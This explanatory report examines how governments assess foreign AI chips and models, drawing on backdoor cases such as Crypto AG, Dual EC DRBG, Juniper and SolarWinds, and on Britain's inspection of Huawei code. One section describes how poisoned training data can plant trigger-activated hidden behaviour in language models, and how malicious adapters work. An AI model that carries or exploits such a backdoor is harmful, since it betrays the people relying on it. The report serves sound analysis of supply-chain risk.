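# How states judge whether foreign AI chips and models can be trusted, in the light of past backdoor cases

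## What is bought, who controls it and what counts as a backdoor

Most governments that want to use artificial intelligence have to buy at least part of it abroad. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, design the chips that train and run AI systems, and American and Chinese companies develop the most capable models. A ministry or army that builds on these products depends on the supplier and on any state that can direct the supplier. It therefore has to judge whether someone abroad could use the product to read its data, shut down its systems or manipulate their answers. Governments faced the same problem with cipher machines and telephone networks long before AI.

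Malaysia faced such a decision in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). The government had signed nothing. Huawei's chips are far behind those of the American company Nvidia, and the US government had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could break US export rules. According to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, the state-linked operator Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country.

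A product is foreign-controlled when another state can use law, ownership or pressure to direct the party that makes, owns, updates or operates it. Malaysia would be buying a foreign-controlled chip from either Huawei or Nvidia. Huawei is subject to Chinese law and Nvidia to American law, and both countries have laws that can compel companies to help their intelligence services.

### The chip, from design to update

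Work on an AI chip starts with a designer such as Nvidia or Huawei, whose engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software. For common functions, they license finished circuit blocks, known as third-party IP, from other firms. Before any silicon exists, the designer's staff, the vendor of a licensed block and the maker of the design software have all had a chance to tamper with the design. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, published a catalogue of threats to custom chips in August 2026. Its 18 categories include design software and licensed blocks, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The agency's index of its reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, lists three more documents solely on how to review licensed blocks.

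Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send the finished layout to a foundry, often in another country, which prints the circuit onto silicon wafers. Foundry staff could alter the layout before printing it. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture, a hardware trojan. An attacker who can modify the chip at this stage can bypass all its other security mechanisms, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), because all software protections run on the altered circuit.

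Such damage is less likely to originate at the foundry than one might expect. Victoria Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, assembled 27 experts to review how the American military checks its chips. The panel judged the risk highest in design, verification, packaging, testing after manufacture, and configuration (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). It considered the fabrication of advanced chips the least vulnerable step, because it would be extremely difficult for an adversary to change anything there unnoticed. Past efforts had nevertheless focused mostly on protecting fabrication.

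Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the American standards agency NIST, also ranked the designer above the manufacturer as a threat. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, they gave a 10 to a designer, an integrator (who combines the circuit blocks) and a manufacturer working together to insert a trojan. The score fell to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They stress that the scores show only the order of the threats. They ranked the designer higher because a designer knows the circuit well enough to hide a change where tests seldom reach, while a manufacturer has to add something to a finished layout, which is easier to spot.

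Neither result should reassure a government in Malaysia's position very much. Tampering during fabrication is hard to hide from someone who knows the design and is checking the chips. The American military can ask a designer it has reason to trust to do that checking. But when the designer is foreign-controlled, the buyer has doubts about the party best able to catch tampering at the foundry.

After fabrication, other plants package the chips and test them. Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can add a trojan to the silicon once it is packaged, but they still treat testing as critical, since a compromised tester would let bad chips through. A company then provisions the chip by loading secret data such as cryptographic keys, and anyone who copies those keys can misuse them later. Next, a board maker mounts the chip beside memory, power regulators and network parts, each from its own supplier.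 Subverting even a simple component might be catastrophic, and NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) gives the example of one that distributes power through a system. For networked equipment, the agency therefore requires each component to be protected at least as well as any other component that trusts it or has an unfiltered connection to it.

The last layer is firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs it. An attacker can replace firmware during manufacture, distribution or a routine update, and the change can survive a factory reset, according to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026). Someone with access to a warehouse can also swap a device for a lookalike. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) adds that firmware is most exposed during programming, repair and refurbishment, because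 technicians reprogram devices for legitimate reasons at these stages and an illegitimate change looks much the same.

The usual defence is to have the device accept only firmware cryptographically signed by a known party, normally the vendor. The signature shows who released an update, but not what the update does. The vendor can therefore still change the product after the buyer has inspected it, as long as the buyer installs updates. A buyer who stops installing them also stops receiving the vendor's fixes for flaws.

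### The model, from training data to use

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, also has a supply chain. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) divides it into software libraries, datasets, the model itself and the applications around it. The developer first collects a huge body of text, much of it written by strangers on the public internet. Someone who plants text there, or an employee who edits the collection, can try to train a hidden behaviour into the model. According to *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), manipulated training data can make a model behave normally except when it receives a particular input, called a trigger, that sets off the hidden behaviour.

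The developer then trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. The developer has by far the most power over the result, because it chooses the data, decides which answers to reward, and could plant a backdoor without having to deceive anyone outside the company. Most models then go through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples for a particular purpose. The developer does some of this, and the buyer or a contractor may do more. Fine-tuning may not remove harmful behaviour the model has already learned. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) cites two studies in which poisoned data making up as little as 0.1% of the total had lasting effects even after extensive fine-tuning.

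Attackers can also exploit the way a model is packaged between developer and user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes malicious adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay the same) and model repositories with code that runs as soon as a user loads the model. The survey recommends signed files, digital fingerprints and loading models in an isolated environment. These measures can establish that a file is the one the developer released, but not whether the developer trained harmful behaviour into it. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so there is no design to check them against, as there is for a chip's circuit.

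Control also depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted service runs on its operator's computers, so the operator can read and keep users' questions and the answers they receive. The operator can also replace or adjust the model at any time, for all customers or for one, without telling anyone. A ministry that tested the service in March therefore does not know whether it is still using the same model in June.

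An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run on their own machines. The weights are numbers that do nothing except through the software that runs them, so the model cannot send data to its developer by itself. The weights also don't change on their own, and the ministry can use a cryptographic hash of the file to confirm that the copy in use is the one it tested. But running the model on the ministry's own machines does not remove behaviour learned in training. If the developer trained the model to slant its answers on some subject, or to write weaker computer code for certain users, it will still do so there.

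In practice the two kinds overlap a little. If a domestic company hosts a foreign open-weight model, that company, not the foreign developer, sees the data. And if a ministry connects its local model to email or a web browser, a hidden behaviour in the model could send data out.

### Backdoor, vulnerability and declared control

A backdoor is a hidden way to read, control or weaken a product, put there on purpose. For example, American and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss firm Crypto AG and had it sell weakened cipher machines to other governments.

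A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018, allowed one program to read another's data. They arose from a technique that processors used to run faster. Nobody has shown that the manufacturers intended them.

A declared control function also gives someone power over a device, but the supplier discloses it. A familiar example is remote wipe, which lets the owner of a stolen phone erase it from afar. Some proposals would put such functions into AI chips. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a firmware update, with no change to the hardware, could enable a chip to detect that it had crossed a border without permission and then disable its main functions.

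Official definitions differ on whether a backdoor must be intentional. NIST's glossary defines a *backdoor* as any undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, without mentioning intent. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes a definition from a 2020 US commission that calls a backdoor an "intentionally designed vulnerability", which makes backdoors a type of vulnerability.

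Companies with a stake in the outcome also distinguish acceptable controls from backdoors. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against any built-in kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. It accepts remote wipe on phones because the feature is optional and the user controls it. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument, but who holds the control does matter to a buyer. The company is less careful about whether access must be secret to count as a backdoor. It calls the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, a backdoor, although the government had announced that access. Such an announcement tells users about a control but doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

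These cases are hard to tell apart from outside because they differ in what people knew and intended, and an inspector has only the product. An inspector might, for example, find a maintenance account that the manual does not mention. MITRE's *Backdoor* entry, from an American research organisation, lists such accounts, along with service modes and debugging features, among the things that can serve as backdoors. EFF's *Backdoor* entry, from a digital rights group, notes that hidden access can have legitimate uses such as troubleshooting. The code would be the same whether an engineer forgot to remove the account or a manager told the engineer to leave it. Someone planting a backdoor also has good reason to make it look like a mistake. When a function is declared, the buyer knows what the supplier says it does, but still has to find out whether it does anything else and who else can operate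 it.

Whether a flaw is a backdoor or an honest mistake may not matter for safety alone, since a hostile state can exploit either. NSA's 2022 definition of hardware assurance covers both an adversary's influence and known vulnerabilities. The distinction matters a good deal for what the buyer does next, because the buyer can ask the supplier to fix a mistake, but would be asking the party that planted the flaw if it is a backdoor.

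### Trust and assurance

Trust is a judgement about what the supplier wants and who can give it orders. Assurance is evidence, gathered by inspection or testing, that a product does what it should and nothing else that matters. The American military's Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) also treats trust as a belief about how another party will act, in a relationship where each side acts for the other's benefit. Rival states lack that relationship, so they have to rely more on assurance.

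The American military has tried two ways to establish trust in its own chips. In its Trusted Foundry programme, people with security clearances manufacture sensitive designs. In a newer approach, analysts check design and production data for signs of interference, such as an unexplained delay during which somebody could have tampered with a batch. Coleman described the older programme as trust in humans and the newer one as trust in data. The panel thought it reasonable to assume, though impossible to prove, that cleared staff had not subverted the process. It wanted both methods for the most demanding uses, and it concluded that people can evaluate assurance from evidence and analysis but cannot measure it as a quantity.

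Assurance usually still requires some trust. The data approach works only if foundries hand over their data. Attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and software, depends on a key built into the chip. A buyer who doubts the manufacturer therefore has reason to doubt the statement too.

The amount of evidence needed depends on what would happen if the product failed or an enemy took it over. NSA sets three levels on that basis. The lowest is for systems whose failure would leave the military's essential capabilities intact, and the agency asks for protection against low-cost attacks that use public technology. The highest is for systems whose failure could threaten the existence of the US government, and it assumes the attacker is a state that has made the attack a national priority.

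At any level, a clean test result is reassuring only to the extent that the test would have found the fault. Suppose a laboratory runs a chip through a million ordinary calculations and every answer is right. This is good evidence against a manufacturing defect, which would probably have spoiled some of the answers, but poor evidence against a hardware trojan that stays inactive until one rare input arrives, because the chip would have passed with or without it. The same applies to a model that answers ten thousand test questions properly but has a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them. Slides for a 2023 conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, distinguish evidence that is too weak to support any conclusion, as in such cases, from evidence that justifies confidence that a claim is true or that it is false.

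## Backdoors that intelligence services put into products and standards

Intelligence services have placed backdoors at several of the points just described. They have owned a supplier outright, shaped a technical standard that companies then built into their products, opened parcels on the way to a customer, and broken into a supplier's computers without its knowledge. All the cases below were eventually exposed, so they can't show how common such backdoors are or how many still work.

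### Owning the supplier: Crypto AG

Crypto AG made cipher machines, which scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It sold them in more than 120 countries, to customers including the governments of Iran, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. Most public knowledge of its owners comes from a Washington Post investigation of February 2020, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The Post and the German broadcaster ZDF had obtained a classified history by CIA historians and a parallel account by the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

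The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Swedish engineer who had grown rich from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he developed a much better one, the CX-52. American codebreakers feared they would lose access to most of the world's secret messages if every government could buy one. William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist and a close friend of Hagelin's, asked him to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. Other countries would get older, weaker models, and the US would pay Hagelin for the lost sales.

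The sources disagree about when this became an agreement. According to the Post, Friedman and Hagelin shook hands on it over dinner in Washington in 1951. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a chronology by two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists, says that American officials turned down Friedman's proposals in 1950 and 1951, but Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted. The National Security Archive believes the first agreement was an offer that Friedman took to the company's headquarters in Zug. Friedman (1955), in *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)*, confirms that he went there in February 1955 to make a proposal. The terms were first put in writing in 1960, when Hagelin signed a licensing agreement with the CIA.

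At first the scheme only kept good machines away from certain countries. That changed in the 1960s, when electronic circuits began to replace gears and Hagelin needed outside help with the technology. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the NSA, realised that a circuit could produce characters that looked random but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The NSA then designed the inner workings of Crypto AG's first all-electronic machine, the H-460.

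In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs and took half each. A Liechtenstein law firm helped hide their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role. A customer had little chance of finding out who controlled the company. The Swiss federal police, with powers no foreign buyer had, tried to find out in 1994 and 1995 and questioned 21 people, including current and former employees and directors. They traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, according to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

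Crypto AG made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. The owners often argued about who counted as friendly. According to Crypto Museum, they started from the rule that all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines, but the NSA kept removing allies from the list, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The CIA and NSA had agreed in 1963 to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different advice on using a machine safely.

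Almost all of these machines used encryption that was weaker than it looked, rather than a secret password or an extra function that an inspector might have found. The exception was a voice encryptor that hid the key at the start of each transmission. The NSA still had to intercept the messages and do the computing to break the weakened encryption, but work that might have taken months sometimes took seconds.

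According to the CIA's historians, Crypto AG machines at times, including in the 1980s, accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded and used for intelligence. They also say American spies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's communications. Crypto Museum, which draws on the same documents, reports that the NSA read about 57% of all the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, compared with an estimated 29% or less without the company. These figures come from people writing about their own success, and outsiders can't check them. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties, which left a large gap in the operation's coverage.

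The owners knew that customers could study the machines they had bought. According to the BND's account, a weakened algorithm therefore had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", which look for patterns in the output. If a customer found the weakness anyway, it had to look like a programming error or a user's mistake.

Austria and Yugoslavia found a weakness in 1974, Italy and Egypt found another in 1976, and the Argentine navy found a third in 1979. These customers complained to the company, which usually supplied an improved algorithm that the NSA could still break with more computing power. The Argentines accepted their replacement and, according to Crypto Museum, mostly wanted to use the flaw against their neighbours.

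Argentina complained again after the Falklands War of 1982, convinced that its machines had helped the British. The company sent its scientific adviser, Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the CIA and BND had placed in the job. He blamed an outdated voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main cipher machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. These governments could show that a machine was weak, but not that anyone had weakened it on purpose.

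The company's own engineers repeatedly found the same weaknesses. Jürg Spörndli worked out that comparing 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message was enough to break one of the company's main models. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired Syria's machines. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the chief executive dismissed Frutiger in 1977.

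Iran's doubts grew in 1986. After a bombing in West Berlin, President Reagan said the US had irrefutable evidence of Libyan involvement and described messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines, and its officials questioned the company's salesman, Hans Bühler, that year. They arrested him in March 1992. Bühler knew nothing about the scheme. Iran held him for nine months and released him after the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied.

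The Post treats the arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions, but Crypto Museum gives another explanation. The charges were spying, bribery, illegal contacts and alcohol, with no mention of rigged machines, and the CIA later thought Iran had wanted a prisoner to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. Iran resumed buying from Crypto AG almost at once, which would be odd if it had concluded the machines were rigged.

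Bühler came home and started talking to journalists. In 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television report that also featured Frutiger, whose identity was concealed. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, suspended or cancelled their contracts with the company. The BND feared exposure and sold its half to the CIA, which became sole owner on 30 June 1994. As encryption moved from machines to software, the company survived on American money until its hidden shareholders sold the remaining assets in 2018.

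Parts of the story were public long before the 2020 leak revealed who owned the company, half a century after the purchase. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had contacts with the company, which called the claims "pure invention", according to the BBC's *How NSA and GCHQ spied on the Cold War world*. In 2015 the BBC found the understanding between Hagelin and Friedman in 52,000 pages that the NSA had declassified. Friedman had left his papers to a library in Virginia, but the library closed parts of the collection at the request of NSA officials, according to a memo from the agency's lawyers, *Trip to the Marshall Library, Lexington, VA* (1984).

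The evidence for this case is now about as good as it can be for a secret operation. American and German officials did not dispute the documents. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation received its own copy of the CIA history and had no doubt it was genuine, though it found mistakes in the passages about Switzerland. The operation's last two decades are less certain, because the CIA history stops in the mid-1990s and the account of how the operation ended relies on unnamed current and former officials.

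The Swiss committee also found confirmation in Swiss files that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak devices. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known this since autumn 1993. It kept the secret and collected technical details so that it too could read other countries' messages, later with American consent. When the federal police investigated the company, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. The ministers in office in 2020 had learned of the affair only the previous autumn, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

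### Writing the standard: Dual EC DRBG and Juniper

An intelligence service can put a backdoor into products without owning the companies that make them if it can influence a standard those companies follow. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved random number generators. One of them, Dual EC DRBG, came from the NSA.

Encryption needs numbers that nobody else can guess, especially for keys. A program gets them from a generator, which starts from a secret internal state, computes output from it and then moves to a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the generator's later output.

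Dual EC DRBG calculates with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. At each step the generator takes a secret number r, outputs rQ and uses rP as its next state. There is a number d for which P = dQ. An outsider given only the two points cannot find d, but anyone who created one point by multiplying the other knows it. That person can multiply an output by d to get d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, which is the generator's next state. The generator trims each output slightly, but a computer can try all the possibilities for the missing part.

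Customers could not tell by examining the two points whether anyone knew the link between them. NIST did not explain where Q came from. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to get US government certification.

In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described a possible backdoor in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. In their experiments, 32 bytes of output were enough to recover the generator's internal state. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, and they could not tell whether anyone knew d, the secret number needed to exploit it. NIST kept the generator in the standard. It was far slower than the alternatives, and many cryptographers assumed that hardly anyone would choose it.

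The American security company RSA made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software library. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (2013) that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. That September, the New York Times article *N.S.A. Able to Foil Basic Safeguards of Privacy on Web* (Perlroth, Larson and Shane) reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It removed the generator from its draft guidance in 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

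So after one year outsiders knew that a backdoor was possible, and after seven they had good evidence of intent. The mathematics is certain. The evidence of intent is strong but less complete than for Crypto AG, because the newspaper described the key memos without printing them and nobody has published d. Michael Wertheimer, a former head of the NSA's research directorate, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 talk was regrettable, but he did not admit to a backdoor.

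The American network company Juniper added Dual EC DRBG to the software of its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, a year after that talk. Companies and government agencies used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between their offices. Juniper replaced the standard's Q with a point of its own. It later assured customers that the design was safe regardless, because the firewalls ran the output through a second generator before using it.

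In December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Checkoway and colleagues (2016), a group of outside cryptographers, analysed the software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. They found that in 2012 somebody had replaced Juniper's Q, one of two constants in the Dual EC random number generator. A second generator, meant to protect users from weaknesses in Dual EC, had never run because of a programming error. The researchers then installed their own Q on a firewall and showed that an eavesdropper who knew the link between the two constants could decrypt its traffic. The intruders had also added a hidden administrator password to a later version, disguised as ordinary debugging text.

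No secret passed from one party to another in the Juniper case, although it is often cited as an example of a backdoor changing hands. Juniper was not using the NSA's constant in its random number generator, and nobody has shown that anyone knew the secret number behind Juniper's own. The intruders took over a design in which whoever chooses that constant can read the traffic. They had to change very little, and the result worked for about three years in equipment that American agencies relied on. Juniper later told members of the US Congress that it blamed a foreign government, which it did not name. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper's investigators had linked the change to a Chinese hacking group. The change certainly took place, but it is not publicly established who made it or why Juniper adopted the generator.

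### Tampering on the way: intercepted parcels and SolarWinds

Even if a supplier is honest and follows a sound standard, an intelligence service can add a backdoor to its product during shipping. Another of Snowden's documents, an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, was published in Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014). In it, an NSA manager explains that staff intercepted network equipment on its way to selected customers, took it to a secret location, installed implants, then resealed the boxes and sent them on. Photographs show staff opening a carton marked with the logo of Cisco, the largest American maker of such equipment. In one example, a device meant for Syria's state telecommunications company contacted the NSA several months after delivery.

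Nothing in the document suggests that Cisco knew about the tampering. Its chief executive wrote to President Obama to protest, and the company later offered to ship to addresses with no obvious link to sensitive customers. Buyers could not rely on an intact seal, because the NSA's staff replaced the packaging. Their best defence would have been to compare the delivered device, including its firmware, with one known to be clean.

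This is direct evidence of the practice, written by someone who ran it. It doesn't show how many parcels the agency opened or when it started, and no such router has surfaced in public. The closest thing to a recovered example is a disc of conference photographs that a scientist received by post after a meeting in Houston in 2009. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that the disc carried advanced spying software and suspected that someone had swapped the disc in transit, but named no country.

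An attacker who gets into a supplier's update system can reach all its customers at once, rather than choosing targets one at a time as when intercepting parcels. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders entered the company's systems in 2019, and from March 2020 it unknowingly sent out Orion updates containing a backdoor. Up to 18,000 customers installed a compromised update, but the intruders actively targeted only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russia denied involvement.

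The updates passed customers' signature checks because SolarWinds itself had signed them. Inspecting the company's stored source code would not have exposed the backdoor either, because that code stayed clean. CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation, explained in *SUNSPOT* (2021) that the intruders inserted their code while SolarWinds' computers were turning the source code into the finished program.

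FireEye, a security company that used Orion, exposed the operation in December 2020, nine months after the first of these updates went out. An employee had noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to a colleague's account. FireEye found that intruders had stolen some of its tools, and eventually traced the break-in to Orion. Several companies have published detailed analyses of the malicious code, so the technical evidence is excellent, but the attribution to Russia rests partly on intelligence that the US government has not released.

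### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018 Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in *The Big Hack*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, that Chinese military operatives had got factories in China to add a tiny chip to circuit boards for servers made by Supermicro, an American company. The chips supposedly gave attackers a way into the machines, and the boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The reporters cited 17 unnamed people who said that someone had tampered with the hardware.

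Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail, and China's government rejected it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. One of the few experts named in the article said publicly that he was uncomfortable with it. Supermicro hired outside investigators to test a sample of its boards, including types it had sold to Apple and Amazon, and they found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg has never withdrawn the story, and in 2021 it published a second article with further sources, which Supermicro also denied.

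Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, demonstrated in December 2018 that an implant of roughly this kind could work. But people can photograph and X-ray an extra chip on a board, and thousands of these servers were in use around the world. Eight years later, nobody has publicly produced such a chip from any of them. This counts heavily against the story as Bloomberg told it, though it doesn't rule out a small operation whose evidence stayed secret.

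### Who found the backdoors

Leakers, defectors, journalists and outside cryptographers exposed most of these backdoors. The tests buyers run before accepting a product usually missed them, for reasons that differed from case to case.

Several Crypto AG customers found that their machines were weak, but none could establish why. Swiss army engineers could not determine from a machine alone whether it had been tampered with, even with an insider's accusation to guide them. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build in weaknesses. The army's signals office advised getting a suspect machine from abroad, but it took until 1982 to borrow one from a neighbouring state. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the office reported a year later that it could neither prove nor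 rule out tampering, although it had noticed that the circuits did not match the user documentation.

Official testing helped the backdoor in Dual EC DRBG. Laboratories checked whether a product followed the standard, so a product that used the standard's suspect points passed. Outside cryptographers found the weakness, and leaked documents provided the evidence that it was intentional. Juniper's firewalls also had a government certificate, but it covered the second generator, which never ran. Juniper itself discovered the change three years after it was made, and outsiders worked out what it meant.

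The interception of parcels became public only through a leak. In the SolarWinds case, a customer, FireEye, found the backdoor, but long after accepting the product and only because the intruders had used it to steal something. Another customer came close to finding it much earlier. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a trial copy of SolarWinds' Orion software in May 2020. The department called in outside experts, including from Microsoft, and bought the software after they failed to find the cause.

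The Supermicro story would be the clearest exception if it were true. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had a smaller company's servers inspected before buying that company in 2015, and that the inspectors found a planted chip. This is the only reported case of a buyer's inspection catching one, but Amazon denies it and nobody has confirmed it.

This tally probably makes testing look less effective than it is, because successful tests are less likely than leaks to be reported. A government that finds a backdoor during testing can quietly reject the product, or keep the discovery secret and use it against other customers, as Argentina apparently wanted to.

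The Swiss committee established that every check of the government's own Crypto AG machines had found them secure, but another Swiss manufacturer did sell the government weak devices. The defence ministry learned of this sometime between 2002 and 2008 and fixed the problem, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary with additional details. The public learned of the weak devices only in 2020, when the Swiss broadcaster SRF identified the manufacturer as Omnisec. Crypto Museum lists Omnisec among the companies that Western intelligence owned.

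Few buyers could copy what the Swiss did. Switzerland had its own codebreakers, and its intelligence service had obtained details of the weakened algorithms, which it could also use to look for similar weaknesses in machines that Switzerland bought. The country's suppliers designed and built the machines in Switzerland, so officials could inspect the work and influence the design. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that a government has almost no such influence over a foreign supplier, and that Switzerland should buy encryption only from Swiss companies.

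## How Britain inspected Huawei's code

Britain spent more than a decade trying to gain that kind of influence over Huawei. It let phone and broadband companies install Huawei's equipment while vetted British specialists examined the software. The reports on their work are the fullest public record of a government inspecting a foreign-controlled product.

### A laboratory that the vendor paid for

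Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after 2004, when it won work on a network upgrade for BT, the country's largest telecoms company. In 2010 Huawei and the government agreed how to manage the risk, and that November the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. But the centre's first duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's public cybersecurity arm, later took over GCHQ's role.

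The staff had to be British nationals with the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Few people had the skills, could get the clearance and were willing to work in Banbury. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*, 359 people applied between April and December 2015. Nine accepted an offer, but one of them then withdrew. The centre's staff grew from 25 in 2014 to 39 at the end of 2020.

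In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for an urgent review of whether the centre was effective, and for GCHQ to supervise it more closely. The government set up the Oversight Board early the next year. A senior GCHQ official chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. The board agreed its annual reports unanimously, so Huawei's executives accepted the criticism in them.

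The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. Its auditors checked whether Huawei could influence the work through the budget, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products or the reporting of results. They found small problems but never a major one. Huawei had once set the staff's bonuses without consulting the centre's managers, and in 2019 three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before they formally went to the NCSC or the operators. The audit did not cover the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ and later the NCSC reviewed, or whether the centre was a sensible way to check Huawei.

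The centre also relied on Huawei to supply what it tested. In 2020 the hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, though the Board saw no harm to the work. The Board was more worried that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to decide which products the centre examined.

The specialists tested some products on their own and others in a copy of an operator's network. They completed five single-product evaluations in 2014 and 42 in 2019. They wrote their own tools to search the code because there was far too much to read. When they found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. Huawei needed to know about the flaw to fix it, but telling Huawei also gave advance notice of a weakness in British networks to a company that China could direct. The centre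 could delay giving Huawei the details of nationally significant flaws, and did so in 2019.

### Matching the installed software to the source code

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. In a step called the build, tools turn the source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that runs on the device. A binary is very hard for a person to read, so inspectors prefer to work on the source code. But their findings apply to the device only if its binary was built from that same code. A vendor could show inspectors one version and ship another, or someone could add code during the build, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

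Binary equivalence is proof that the software running in a product was built from the source code that inspectors examined. To establish it, the inspectors build the software themselves from that code and compare the result with the binary that operators install. The two files can differ in harmless details such as the time of the build, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. This works only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same code and tools give the same result each time.

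A perfect match shows which code is running, but the Board stressed that it does not show that the code is well written or secure. Nor does it verify the chips the code runs on. If the vendor supplies the build tools, anything those tools add will appear in both copies, so comparing them will not reveal it.

The centre first tried to establish binary equivalence in 2011 and could not, because it did not have all the code. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts needed for the features that British operators had bought, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide the full code and the systems used to build it. It sent all the code again during 2017, and every new package was larger than the old one, which meant the centre had been inspecting incomplete source code for about six years. Nobody has shown that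 Huawei left anything out in order to hide it.

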